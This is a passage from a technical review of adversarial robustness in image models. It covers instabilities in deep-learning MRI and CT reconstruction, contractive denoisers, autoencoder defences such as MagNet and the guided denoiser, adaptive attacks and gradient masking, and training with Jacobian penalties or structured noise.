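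Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, tested six published networks for MRI and CT. An earlier version of the work, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), gives the attack. For a network f, it searches by gradient ascent for an image perturbation r that makes

½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − ½λ‖r‖²

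as large as possible. The second term keeps r small, and a larger λ keeps it smaller. A variant measures the distance of the output from the true image instead of from f(y).

Barely visible perturbations produced severe artefacts in three of the MRI networks and more moderate ones in a CT network. For Deep MRI, one of the MRI networks, the researchers stopped the search for damaging perturbations at three stages. The largest perturbation ruined the picture so obviously that a clinician would reject it. The smallest was invisible but produced false features that could pass for anatomy. With AUTOMAP, another MRI network, a small heart symbol drawn into a brain scan faded away as the perturbation grew. A classical method without a neural network reconstructed the same perturbed scans with little or no damage.

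The team also tested larger, visible changes by adding letters and playing-card symbols to the scans. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost these details completely, while Deep MRI reproduced them well even though its training data contained none. Networks that did well on one of the two tests tended to do badly on the other. This fits the theory of gains, since a network that responds weakly to its input resists perturbations but also loses unfamiliar details.

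Antun and colleagues suggest that harmful perturbations need not be rare. When they added random Gaussian noise to the smallest Deep MRI perturbation, the artefact remained, so a whole region around that perturbation is harmful. They infer that noise will typically have some non-zero probability of landing in such a region. But that probability can be extremely small. Even in 784 dimensions, the chance that a random vector has at least half its length along one given direction is below 1 in 10⁴⁸. Many harmful directions would raise the odds, but Gaussian noise alone is an unlikely cause. Antun and colleagues expect the cause to be ordinary noise combined with something more specific, such as a patient's movement or a fault in the scanner. Those disturbances are structured, and nobody has a good estimate of how often they point in a harmful direction.

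Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method with mathematical guarantees of stability. It picks the image with the smallest sum of absolute brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, among all images that agree with the measurements to within a tolerance. The tasks ranged from reconstructing short artificial signals and MNIST digits to reconstructing knee scans of 320 by 320 pixels from about a sixth as many measurements as pixels.

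Their attack looked for the e that maximises the reconstruction error, subject to a fixed limit on ‖e‖. They attacked the classical method in the same way, by writing out its iterations as one chain of steps and differentiating through it. They also tuned the classical method to each noise level, but did not do this for the networks.

In every setting tested, the networks were at least as resistant to adversarial perturbations as total-variation minimisation. Adversarial perturbations did more damage than random noise of the same size, but the gap was similar for both approaches. On artificial images of ellipses measured as in MRI, the networks' errors were almost imperceptible until the perturbation reached about 3 per cent of the magnitude of the measurements, and false ellipses appeared at 8 per cent, the highest level tested. On the knee scans, strong perturbations added small vessel-like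 structures in the outer fat but left the medically important centre largely unaffected. Random noise of the same size did not add these structures.

When the researchers gave the classical method the measurements they had perturbed to fool a network, it reconstructed the same false ellipses. The attack had put evidence for an ellipse into the data, so a method that reconstructs real ellipses would reconstruct the false one too. This is similar to perturbing a denoiser's input along its signal directions. By contrast, the perturbations of Antun and colleagues did not have the same effect on their classical method, so they probably exploited errors particular to the networks.

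The tests differ in several ways that help explain the opposite conclusions:

- **The attack on the classical method.** Antun and colleagues gave their classical method perturbations made for the networks, which is a static attack from its point of view. Genzel and colleagues computed new ones for it. Only the latter test shows how the classical method behaves in its own worst case.
- **The size of the perturbation.** Antun and colleagues penalised size and judged the results mainly by eye. Genzel and colleagues fixed the size and plotted the error against it, which allows a matched comparison.
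- **The networks.** Antun and colleagues tested published networks as they found them. Genzel and colleagues trained their own and added random noise to the measurements in training. Without that noise, the error of one of their networks rose sharply when the adversarial perturbation reached about 15 per cent.

Genzel and colleagues suspect that the missing noise made the published networks unstable. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP was trained with white noise on its measurements and still failed badly. They also say they do not claim that every network is stable. Together, the two studies show that a network can have severe instabilities that ordinary testing misses, but that such instabilities are not inevitable. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a third group, Darestani and colleagues, also found classical methods sensitive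 and the networks more robust.

Some instability comes from the measurements. Suppose two plausible images differ by a length of 1, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. A method that reconstructs both correctly has a gain of 100 between them, so an attacker can change one reconstruction into the other with a perturbation of length 0.01. A method can avoid this only by getting at least one of the images wrong. For this reason, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that no reconstruction can combine perfect accuracy, stability and freedom from invented details. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) also cites strong theoretical evidence that highly accurate network solutions are unstable, but shows that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise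 is large.

An ordinary denoiser doesn't face this difficulty. It receives every pixel, so two clean images differ by as much at its input as they should at its output, and reproducing both requires a gain of only 1. The worst results for MRI therefore don't apply directly to DAEs. It is still an open question whether a denoiser could perform well with its gain held to 1 everywhere.

### Denoisers with a limit on their gain

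A denoiser is contractive if the distance between any two outputs is less than a fixed fraction, below 1, of the distance between the inputs. Shukla and Nair built a network of 30 layers intended to have this property by design. Each layer takes the current estimate x and the original noisy image y, and does three things:

1. It mixes them, giving z = (1 − α)x + αy, where α is a learned number between 0 and 1.
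2. It splits z into wavelets, which are small wave patterns of different sizes and positions, moves the strengths of the fine ones towards zero by a learned amount, and reassembles the image.
3. It applies a convolution whose largest gain is at most 1/((1 − α) + ε), where ε is a small positive number.

Suppose two estimates differ by a length of 1. Mixing reduces the difference to 1 − α. The wavelet step can't increase it, because splitting and reassembling preserve lengths, and moving two numbers towards zero by the same amount never increases the gap between them. After the convolution, the difference is at most (1 − α)/((1 − α) + ε), which is less than 1. The limits for successive layers multiply, so the limit for the whole stack is also below 1. The method finds the largest gain of a convolution exactly by converting it to the frequency domain, where it becomes a separate small matrix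 for each frequency, and taking the largest singular value among those matrices.

This proof has a gap because it holds y fixed while x varies. Perturbing the noisy image also changes y, which enters every layer. With α = 0.5, a negligible ε and the noisy image as the starting estimate, the same steps give a limit on the ratio of output change to input change that grows by 1 in each layer, reaching 31 after 30 layers. The trained network may never come near that limit, but the proof does not establish the stated guarantee that the output changes by no more than the input.

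The experiments are more encouraging. Shukla and Nair perturbed noisy images along the gradient of a loss and measured how much the output changed. As the perturbation grew, the change increased much more slowly for their network than for DnCNN or Restormer, and it was nearly negligible in the example they show. But a denoiser that preserves the differences between photographs must pass some perturbations through at nearly full size, so the attack probably did not find the most damaging direction.

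The loss in quality is moderate. The table lists PSNR in dB on a standard set of colour photographs with Gaussian noise. D-DRS is an earlier denoiser with a proven gain limit of 1. The first row is DnCNN with each layer scaled down to meet the same limit.

| Denoiser | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN, scaled down | 24.98 | 22.78 | 20.43 |
| D-DRS | 30.07 | 27.51 | 24.11 |
| Shukla and Nair | 32.74 | 29.78 | 25.61 |
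| DnCNN | 33.63 | 30.72 | 26.52 |
| Restormer | 33.85 | 30.90 | 26.65 |

At σ = 15, the output of a scaled-down ordinary network is hardly better than the noisy photograph. The new design comes within about 1.1 dB of Restormer, with 29 per cent more squared error. It falls further behind on grey-scale pictures of city buildings, which are full of fine repeated detail. At σ = 25, it reaches 26.94 dB on these pictures and DnCNN reaches 29.36 dB, so its squared error is about 75 per cent higher than DnCNN's. Restormer has some 70 times as many weights as the new design, which may account for part of the gap between them, but DnCNN has less than twice as many.

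Even a valid limit of 1 would only stop a denoiser from amplifying a perturbation. The ideal linear denoiser for Gaussian data already meets that limit, yet it lets perturbations in the signal directions through. The limit helps more when a program applies a denoiser many times, because amplified errors can then build up. Shukla and Nair applied the denoisers repeatedly to double the resolution of blurred photographs. Restormer, the best of the five in the table at removing Gaussian noise, reached 24.51 dB, while the contractive network reached 25.61 dB. The ranking may have changed because the errors that remain between steps are unlikely to resemble independent Gaussian noise.

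## Denoising autoencoders placed in front of a classifier

Placing a denoiser in front of a classifier can add protection without retraining the classifier. Gu and Rigazio were the first to try this with autoencoders, in 2014.

### The digit experiments of 2014

Gu and Rigazio used four MNIST classifiers: two plain networks with two hidden layers each, one network built on an autoencoder, and one convolutional network. Each classified at least 98 per cent of clean test digits correctly. Static perturbations with a typical change per pixel of 0.084 to 0.098 raised the error rates to between 99.6 and 100 per cent.

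Gu and Rigazio first tried to counter adversarial images with random noise, assuming that the images sat in small "blind spots" and that a small random change would move them out. For the convolutional network, adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the input and all hidden layers restored the correct classification of a little over 35 per cent of the adversarial digits. Blurring the images with a small Gaussian filter still left error rates of 44 to 68 per cent. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots were fairly large, which fits a nearly flat boundary with a whole region of errors behind it.

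Next they trained DAEs on digits with independent Gaussian noise, without showing them any adversarial images. They also trained an autoencoder with three hidden layers to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave clean digits unchanged. The table gives error rates in per cent on static adversarial digits after denoising. The last two columns give the average change per pixel needed to fool the classifier alone and the classifier combined with the autoencoder trained on adversarial digits.

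| Classifier | DAE, σ = 0.1 | DAE, σ = 0.5 | Trained on adversarial digits | Size, alone | Size, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 100 units per layer | 5.0 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Plain, 200 units per layer | 4.9 | 10.6 | 2.2 | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based | 11.5 | 16.3 | 2.7 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 9.1 | 15.3 | 2.6 | 0.095 | 0.038 |

A DAE trained only on random noise therefore corrected about nine in ten static errors. The static perturbations happened to be almost as large as the weaker training noise, which was Gaussian with σ = 0.1. Stronger training noise forces a DAE to discard more detail, which may be why σ = 0.5 gave worse results.

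The autoencoder trained on adversarial digits did better still, and it also worked for classifiers it had not trained with. When Gu and Rigazio tested each autoencoder on perturbations made for the other three classifiers, error rates ranged from 2.2 to 9.2 per cent. Static perturbations for different networks evidently have enough in common for one filter to remove them.

### Attacking both networks together

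The last column of the table gives the results when Gu and Rigazio treated the autoencoder and classifier as a single network and computed new perturbations for it. The typical length of a successful perturbation fell from 2.4 to 1.4 for the first plain network and from 2.7 to 1.1 for the convolutional one. They say that the DAEs trained on Gaussian noise had the same weakness, but don't report perturbation lengths for them.

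Part of the difference may come from how they ran the attack. For each dataset, they used a single setting to balance the size of the perturbation against its success, and chose it so that at least 99 per cent of images were misclassified. Images that were easy to get misclassified could then receive larger perturbations than necessary. The sizes are therefore upper estimates, and the excess may differ between networks.

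Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder trained on adversarial digits had extra blind spots because its training ignored the classifier's task. Squared error counts every pixel equally, whereas a classifier depends on some patterns far more than others. But this can't fully explain why the combination was weaker than the classifier alone, which requires the autoencoder to enlarge some perturbations or move clean digits closer to a decision boundary. Clean digits still gave error rates of only 1.1 to 2.1 per cent after passing through it. If it returned them almost unchanged, the perturbation sizes in the table imply that it enlarged perturbations in the harmful directions by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.5.

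They blame the DAE's vulnerability on imperfect training. An ideal DAE can also amplify a perturbation, but mainly about halfway between two plausible images. A perturbation of length 1.4 can reach such a midpoint only if the images are less than 2.8 apart, which is the distance produced by switching eight pixels from black to white. Few digits with different labels are likely to be that similar. So if the DAE and classifier together failed at about this perturbation size, errors in the trained DAE are the more likely cause.

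They concluded that a robust network must be trained end to end, taking the classifier's final output into account, and proposed the Deep Contractive Network, a classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to changes in the input. Others kept the denoising autoencoder as a separate filter and tried to improve it.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders in two ways. A detector rejects images that look abnormal, and a reformer passes the remaining images through an autoencoder before classification. Both learn from clean images, without adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder was a DAE trained with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.025).

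The simplest detector measures the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖, where x is the input image and AE(x) is the autoencoder's output, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold for MNIST so that each detector rejected at most 0.1 per cent of clean validation images. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's output probabilities for x and AE(x). A large difference between these probabilities is suspicious even when the two images look almost the same.

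The detector and reformer complement each other. The reformer has a good chance of removing small perturbations that the detector misses, while large perturbations that may survive the reformer produce a large reconstruction error, which makes them easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen found that performance dipped for perturbations of intermediate strength, where neither part worked at its best, though the system still handled more than 80 per cent of them.

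MagNet was tested against ten attacks on each dataset, all computed against the classifier alone. It rejected or correctly classified more than 99 per cent of the adversarial MNIST images from nine of the attacks and 92 per cent from the tenth. On CIFAR-10 the figures ranged from 76.3 to 100 per cent. Some of these figures are higher than the accuracy on clean images because rejections count as successes. Adding MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4 to 99.1 per cent on MNIST and from 90.6 to 86.8 per cent on CIFAR-10.

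Meng and Chen also attacked the reformer and classifier together, without the detectors, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero. They regarded this as unavoidable and proposed making the defence unpredictable instead. They trained eight autoencoders, with an extra loss term that rewarded differences between their outputs, and picked one at random for each use. Perturbations made for one autoencoder almost never worked on another, so accuracy recovered to about 81 per cent.

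The 81 per cent figure is an average over the attacker's guesses. The attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight, when accuracy is zero, and the wrong one seven times in eight, when accuracy is about 92.5 per cent, which gives 0.875 × 92.5 ≈ 81 per cent. The test assumes that the attacker targets a single autoencoder, but an attacker could also search for a perturbation that works on many of them.

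Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, carried out such a search. They assumed the attacker knew how MagNet worked but not the weights of its autoencoders. They trained their own similar autoencoders and looked for perturbations that got past all of them at once. These perturbations also got past the real defence, which they had not used in the search, in 99 per cent of cases on MNIST and 100 per cent on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the average length of the perturbations rose from 1.64 without MagNet to 2.25 with it, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.30 to 0.45.

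In this test, fooling the defended classifier took somewhat larger perturbations than fooling the undefended one, the reverse of what Gu and Rigazio found. The comparison favors MagNet, because the attacker also had to evade the detectors and did not know the autoencoders' weights. An attacker who knew the weights might have succeeded with smaller perturbations. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes another weakness of MagNet, its vulnerability to perturbations chosen to keep the sum of the absolute pixel changes small.

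Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a filter trained to clean up adversarial images by making them indistinguishable from real ones. They had full access, and every attack succeeded. The average length of the perturbation rose only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST, and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial images were on average 4.3 away from the originals before filtering and 5.8 after, so the filter had made them worse. Some of that distance may be ordinary reconstruction error, which also affects clean images. But faint lines in the adversarial images became more pronounced after filtering, which is direct evidence that the filter amplified the perturbation.

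### Small errors that grow inside the classifier

A filter can also fail without amplifying the perturbation, if the classifier reacts strongly to the little that remains of it. Liao, Liang and colleagues investigated this on ImageNet photographs in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). They trained their denoisers on 210,000 adversarial images made from 30,000 originals, with the sum of absolute pixel errors as the loss. One denoiser was a convolutional DAE with a bottleneck. Another was a U-Net, which has connections that carry fine detail past the bottleneck. It estimated the perturbation to subtract instead of reconstructing the whole image.

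The U-Net restored pixels much better than the DAE. For static perturbations of up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, the U-Net reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, while the DAE reduced it to 0.0360. But the classifier correctly classified 36.7 per cent of the DAE's outputs and only 13.8 per cent of the U-Net's, which was slightly lower than its accuracy without a denoiser.

The DAE's average error was also 0.0360 on clean images, so most of it was probably lost detail unrelated to the attack. Losing this detail reduced accuracy on clean images from 76.7 to 58.3 per cent, but it seems to have removed much of the perturbation as well. Average pixel error doesn't distinguish lost detail from remaining perturbation, and the U-Net's smaller error evidently included more of what misled the classifier.

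Liao and colleagues followed the remaining perturbation through the classifier. At each layer l they measured

‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖,

where f_l gives the layer's values, x is the clean image and x′ is the altered one. Averaged over 30 images, the perturbation left by the U-Net started small and grew from layer to layer. At the top, it was almost as large as for the original attack and much larger than for Gaussian noise. They call this the error amplification effect. It is the classifier's own sensitivity to particular directions, which denoising had reduced in size but not in kind.

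Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, separated this effect from the faults of any particular denoiser. They randomly deleted part of the known perturbation from adversarial photographs, which simulates an ideal denoiser that never damages the picture. For one-step perturbations of 8 on the 0–255 scale, deleting half of the perturbation barely changed accuracy. Deleting 80 per cent raised accuracy only from 11 to 17 per cent, compared with 79 per cent on clean images.

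A simple calculation explains most of this. In a linear model, keeping a random fifth of a perturbation of size 8 changes the score about as much as a full perturbation of size 1.6. Niu and colleagues report that one-step attacks of size 1 and 2 left accuracies of 16.4 and 11 per cent, so 17 per cent is close to what one would expect. The original attack was several times larger than necessary, so a denoiser that removes most of it may still leave enough to fool the classifier. The share of a perturbation removed is therefore a poor measure of protection unless one also knows how much larger the perturbation was than it needed to be.

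*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proves that an autoencoder can have almost no reconstruction error under attack while the classifier behind it remains vulnerable. The proof constructs one example, so it does not show how common the problem is.

### The guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues' remedy was to measure the denoiser's error inside the classifier instead of in the pixels. Their high-level representation guided denoiser learns to minimise

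‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖,

where x* is the adversarial image and ‖·‖ is again the sum of absolute differences. The layer l is either the last convolutional layer or the logits, the scores that the classifier turns into probabilities. The classifier's weights stay fixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and on perturbed ones, with the maximum change per pixel on the 0–255 scale. The last column uses perturbations made for a different classifier, Inception v4. Ensemble adversarial training, the comparison method, trains a classifier on perturbations computed for several networks.

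| Defence | Clean | Static, size 4 | Static, size 16 | Other classifier, size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

With the same network design, changing the loss raised accuracy from 13.8 to 69.2 per cent under the larger static attack. The denoiser also protected a different classifier and worked on 250 kinds of object that Liao and colleagues had left out of its training. A related version won a 2017 competition among 107 teams, in which the organisers tested each defence on attacks submitted by participants.

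The guided denoiser's outputs contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images it received, so it is not really a denoiser in the usual sense. Liao and colleagues infer that it removes some of the perturbation and adds a "favorable perturbation" that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. It thus uses the same sensitivity that an attacker exploits.

They describe their attacks as white-box but concede in a footnote that others would call them oblivious, because the attacker ignored the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified projected gradient descent on the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to zero with no pixel changed by more than 4 on the 0–255 scale. Attacks aimed at a chosen label succeeded 100 per cent of the time.

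The guided denoiser was trained using the classifier's own features, but it did not resist even small adaptive attacks. This counts against Gu and Rigazio's explanation that autoencoders are vulnerable mainly because they are trained without the classifier. Using the classifier in training is not enough when the denoiser is still trained only on a fixed set of perturbations, none of them aimed at the denoiser itself.

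### When the gradient misleads the attacker

The guided denoiser looked robust because its makers had tested the wrong attack. A defence can also look robust under an adaptive attack if the attack fails for technical reasons. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how this happens through gradient masking, where the gradient gives an attacker no useful direction even though some nearby inputs are still misclassified.

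For example, suppose a filter replaces each pixel value x by 1/(1 + e^(−10,000(x − 0.5))), which makes almost every pixel fully black or white. At x = 0.45 the slope is about 10⁻²¹³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An attacker who computes the gradient would conclude that the pixel has no influence, even though raising it by 0.051 turns the output from black to white.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. It may contain steps with no correct derivative, such as rounding. It may use randomness, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may apply networks so many times in a row that the gradient becomes extremely small or large. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, they found that seven relied on one of these effects. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the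 other partly. An ordinary autoencoder has none of these features by design. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker can often defeat a smooth filter by taking the gradient through the filter and classifier together.

Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, explicitly aimed to make gradients uninformative. They trained an autoencoder on about 100 million photographs, then adjusted only its decoder for a given classifier. They argue that gradients passing back through the encoder contain information about the image's structure but not its class, so attackers can't use them. As evidence, they compared maps of gradient strength with and without the autoencoder and found little similarity (0.17, where identical maps score 1).

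Even if the combined network's gradient looks little like the classifier's own, it may still be useful to an attacker, because it gives the direction in which the combined network's loss rises fastest. The maps also leave out the gradient's signs, which an attacker needs to know whether to brighten or darken a pixel. The comparison therefore can't show that causing an error takes a larger change to the input.

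Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is missing errors which exist:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack that does without the gradient succeeds more often than one that uses it.
- Some images remain correctly classified even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds errors within the size limit where the gradient attack finds none.
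- Raising the size limit does not raise the success rate.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends more checks. One is to create perturbations that fool a similar substitute network and try them on the real one. Another is to repeat an attack with twice as many steps, since a higher success rate would mean the first attempt had stopped too early. The paper also recommends trying at least 10,000 random perturbations of the permitted size on each image. This can reveal that an attack is broken, but it can't replace a working attack because random draws can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random draws, a million draws have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it, according to the paper's calculation.

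Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that people had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although some masked gradients show none of them. Researchers also still overlook the signs. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), two existing tests would have revealed the masking in a recent defence, which was not an autoencoder. One was to plot the loss over a flat slice through the space of images, where the surface was so spiky that following the gradient was unlikely to succeed.

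### Accuracy in plain Gaussian noise

An easier check is to measure errors in Gaussian noise, which requires no attack. A defence that moves errors farther away should usually also make fewer mistakes in such noise. Ford and colleagues found no such improvement for some published defences, including the guided denoiser. They attribute these failures to vanishing gradients, but that can't be right for the guided denoiser, since an unmodified gradient attack defeated it. The noise check still revealed its weakness, because the check doesn't depend on why the original evaluation went wrong.

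The check is much less informative for a DAE trained on Gaussian noise. The DAE has learned to remove this noise, so accuracy in noise will probably improve whether or not it takes larger adversarial perturbations to fool the classifier. In the linear example, robustness to both improved by a factor of 3.1. But a nonlinear DAE can have low gain in most directions and a gain above 1 in a few. Such a DAE would pass the check and still make the classifier easier to attack. Failing the check isn't conclusive either, because the adversarially trained digit classifier that Ford and colleagues tested resisted small perturbations but was no better in noise.

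### The case for a filter

Liao and colleagues argue that defences should be judged mainly on black-box attacks, in which the attacker lacks the network's weights, because these are more likely in practice. Their guided denoiser raised accuracy from 41.0 to 72.2 per cent on perturbations made for another classifier, and lowered accuracy on clean images by only half a percentage point. This is a worthwhile gain for someone who expects attackers to reuse perturbations made for undefended networks.

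But the attacker in that test lacked the weights and also ignored the denoiser. The second limitation matters a great deal, because Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet without its autoencoders' weights by training substitutes. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, and they call resistance to an unaware attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". A defender may keep a small secret, such as a fresh random choice for each image, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. MagNet's random choice of autoencoder may qualify, but its autoencoders were too similar for the secret to give much protection.

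Some researchers argue that autoencoders are inherently robust because they may rely on features that small perturbations hardly change. The linear example partly supports this idea, because a denoiser can remove the part of a perturbation that lies in directions where the data hardly vary. In tests, the size of the perturbation needed to fool the system rose by 37 to 50 per cent with MagNet and by 6 to 67 per cent with APE-GAN, but fell by 41 to 60 per cent in Gu and Rigazio's experiments.

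On MNIST, MagNet's whole system of detectors and reformers did only slightly better than a simpler alternative, which was to train the classifier directly on images with Gaussian noise and use no filter. Carlini and Wagner found that the perturbations needed to fool these noise-trained classifiers were 30 per cent longer than for ordinary classifiers on MNIST and 18 per cent longer on CIFAR-10. Autoencoders trained against adversarial perturbations and diffusion models that add fresh noise before removing it are different methods and need separate tests.

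Researchers still publish autoencoder filters with weaker tests than these. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, from December 2025, tested its filter only on Perlin noise. The noise reduced the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and locating objects, from 0.289 to 0.164. The filter raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5 per cent of the loss. When the test required more precise locations, the filter lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160.

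The weak result is unsurprising. The autoencoder was trained only on clean images, so it was not a DAE, and its code was larger than its input (1.28 million numbers for an image of 480,000). It could therefore reduce its loss by learning to copy its input, in which case it would also copy any noise. The paper acknowledges that it did not test gradient-based attacks or attackers who knew about the filter.

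## Training on structured noise and penalising sensitivity

After their autoencoder filters failed, Gu and Rigazio concluded that robustness has to come from training the whole system towards its final output. Researchers have since penalised a network's sensitivity and trained it on noise with a chosen structure. They have also trained denoisers on adversarial perturbations, moved the denoising inside the classifier, and added more random noise than the task contains.

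### Penalising the Jacobian

A direct approach is to add a penalty on the Jacobian of the classifier's outputs to its loss, as the contractive autoencoder does for its code. Gu and Rigazio found this too expensive to compute, so their Deep Contractive Network penalises each layer separately. To the usual loss it adds, for every layer j,

λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖,

where hⱼ is the layer's output, h₀ is the image and the norm is the Frobenius norm. By the chain rule, the network's Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so making every layer less sensitive limits the sensitivity of the whole. The layer-wise penalty is stricter than it needs to be, however. If one layer responds strongly to a pattern that the next layer ignores, the output doesn't depend on the pattern, but the penalty is still high. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that this limits what the network can represent.

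In direct attacks on the trained networks, the penalty raised the typical change per pixel needed to cause an error in the smaller plain network from 0.084 to 0.107, and the length of the whole change from 2.4 to 3.0. That network's error on clean digits also rose, from 1.8 to 2.3 per cent. For the other three classifiers, the required change rose by 8 to 17 per cent. The penalty was also compared with Gaussian training noise of σ = 0.1 on the larger plain network.

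| Training | Clean error | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.087 |
| Noise on the input | 1.8% | 0.095 |
| Noise on the input and hidden layers | 2.0% | 0.099 |
| Contractive penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 |
| Penalty and input noise | 2.2% | 0.108 |

At the same clean error, the penalty did only 3 per cent better than random noise in every layer. One would expect a small difference, because Bishop showed that weak noise acts as a penalty on derivatives.

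Both methods limit the average gain, which only loosely limits the largest gain in a denoiser. The limit is tighter for a classifier because it has few outputs. If a classifier computes a single score, its Jacobian is one gradient vector, whose length is both the Frobenius norm and the largest gain. With ten outputs, the two can differ by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2, compared with 28 for a denoiser of 784-pixel images. Training on random noise can therefore make a classifier harder to attack, although the gap between random and chosen perturbations remains.

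### Noise with a chosen covariance

Someone who knows what kind of perturbation to expect can train on noise with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. If the noise ξ is small and has mean zero, a network with Jacobian J changes its output by about Jξ. The mean squared length of this change is

E[‖Jξ‖²] = E[tr(JξξᵀJᵀ)] = tr(JΣJᵀ),

because the average of ξξᵀ is Σ. For isotropic noise this is Bishop's penalty, σ²‖J‖²_F. In general, if the noise has principal directions v₁, v₂, … with variances s₁, s₂, …, the penalty equals

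s₁‖Jv₁‖² + s₂‖Jv₂‖² + …

The penalty weights each squared gain in proportion to the noise variance in its direction. Compared with isotropic noise of the same length, row noise on a 28-by-28 image penalises the 28 row directions 28 times as heavily and does not penalise the other 756 directions.

The Gaussian example, with variance 1 in 16 signal directions and 0.001 in the other 768, shows the drawback of training on structured noise. Suppose the training noise keeps its length of 2.8 but lies entirely in the signal directions, with variance 0.49 in each. The best gain in those directions falls from 0.990 to 1/1.49 = 0.67, so the denoiser removes a third of a structured perturbation but also a third of every difference between images there. The other directions contain no training noise, so the gain in them rises from 0.091 to 1, and isotropic noise passes through almost unchanged.

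Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of penalty to classifiers in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*. Their penalty is ½gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the image. They estimated Σ from adversarial perturbations computed during training, using a running average that gave each new batch a weight of one tenth. For colour images, they assumed that the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them.

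The first tests used random noise with long-range correlations. For each CIFAR-10 image, 100 noise samples were drawn and the most harmful one was used. With the longest correlations, the structured penalty gave over 25 per cent higher accuracy than an isotropic one. When the noise had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 65.8 per cent with the structured penalty, 48.7 with the isotropic penalty and 46.5 with ordinary training. In these tests the penalty apparently used the covariance of the test noise, so the results show how much a defender gains by knowing that covariance in advance.

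The structure made no clear difference against projected gradient descent. With pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.0 per cent with the structured penalty and 11.2 per cent with either the isotropic penalty or ordinary training. Adversarial training reached 40.5 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 84.3 to 77.7 per cent. At a limit of 4, with the penalties set separately, both penalties raised accuracy under attack from 17 per cent to 46–48 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 84 per cent to 80–82 per cent. Adversarial training did better, with 57.8 per cent under attack and 81.8 per cent on clean images.

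Roth and colleagues attribute the missing advantage to the short range of the correlations in adversarial perturbations, which makes their covariance resemble that of isotropic noise. Averaging may also contribute, because a single Σ mixes the perturbations of thousands of images and can lose the direction that is dangerous for each image.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) put structured noise inside the network in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They trained a small convolutional classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale pictures of clothing, and recorded how the values in its second layer changed when they modified the images. They then added Gaussian noise to that layer, with the same covariance as those changes, and retrained the later layers on clean images. For comparison, they used uncorrelated noise with a separate variance for each unit,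 and isotropic noise, both with the same total variance. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test images modified in the same way as the images used to compute the covariance.

| Modification | Full covariance | Separate variances | Isotropic | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 0.16 per pixel | 35 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Square attack (no gradients), 0.16 per pixel | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |
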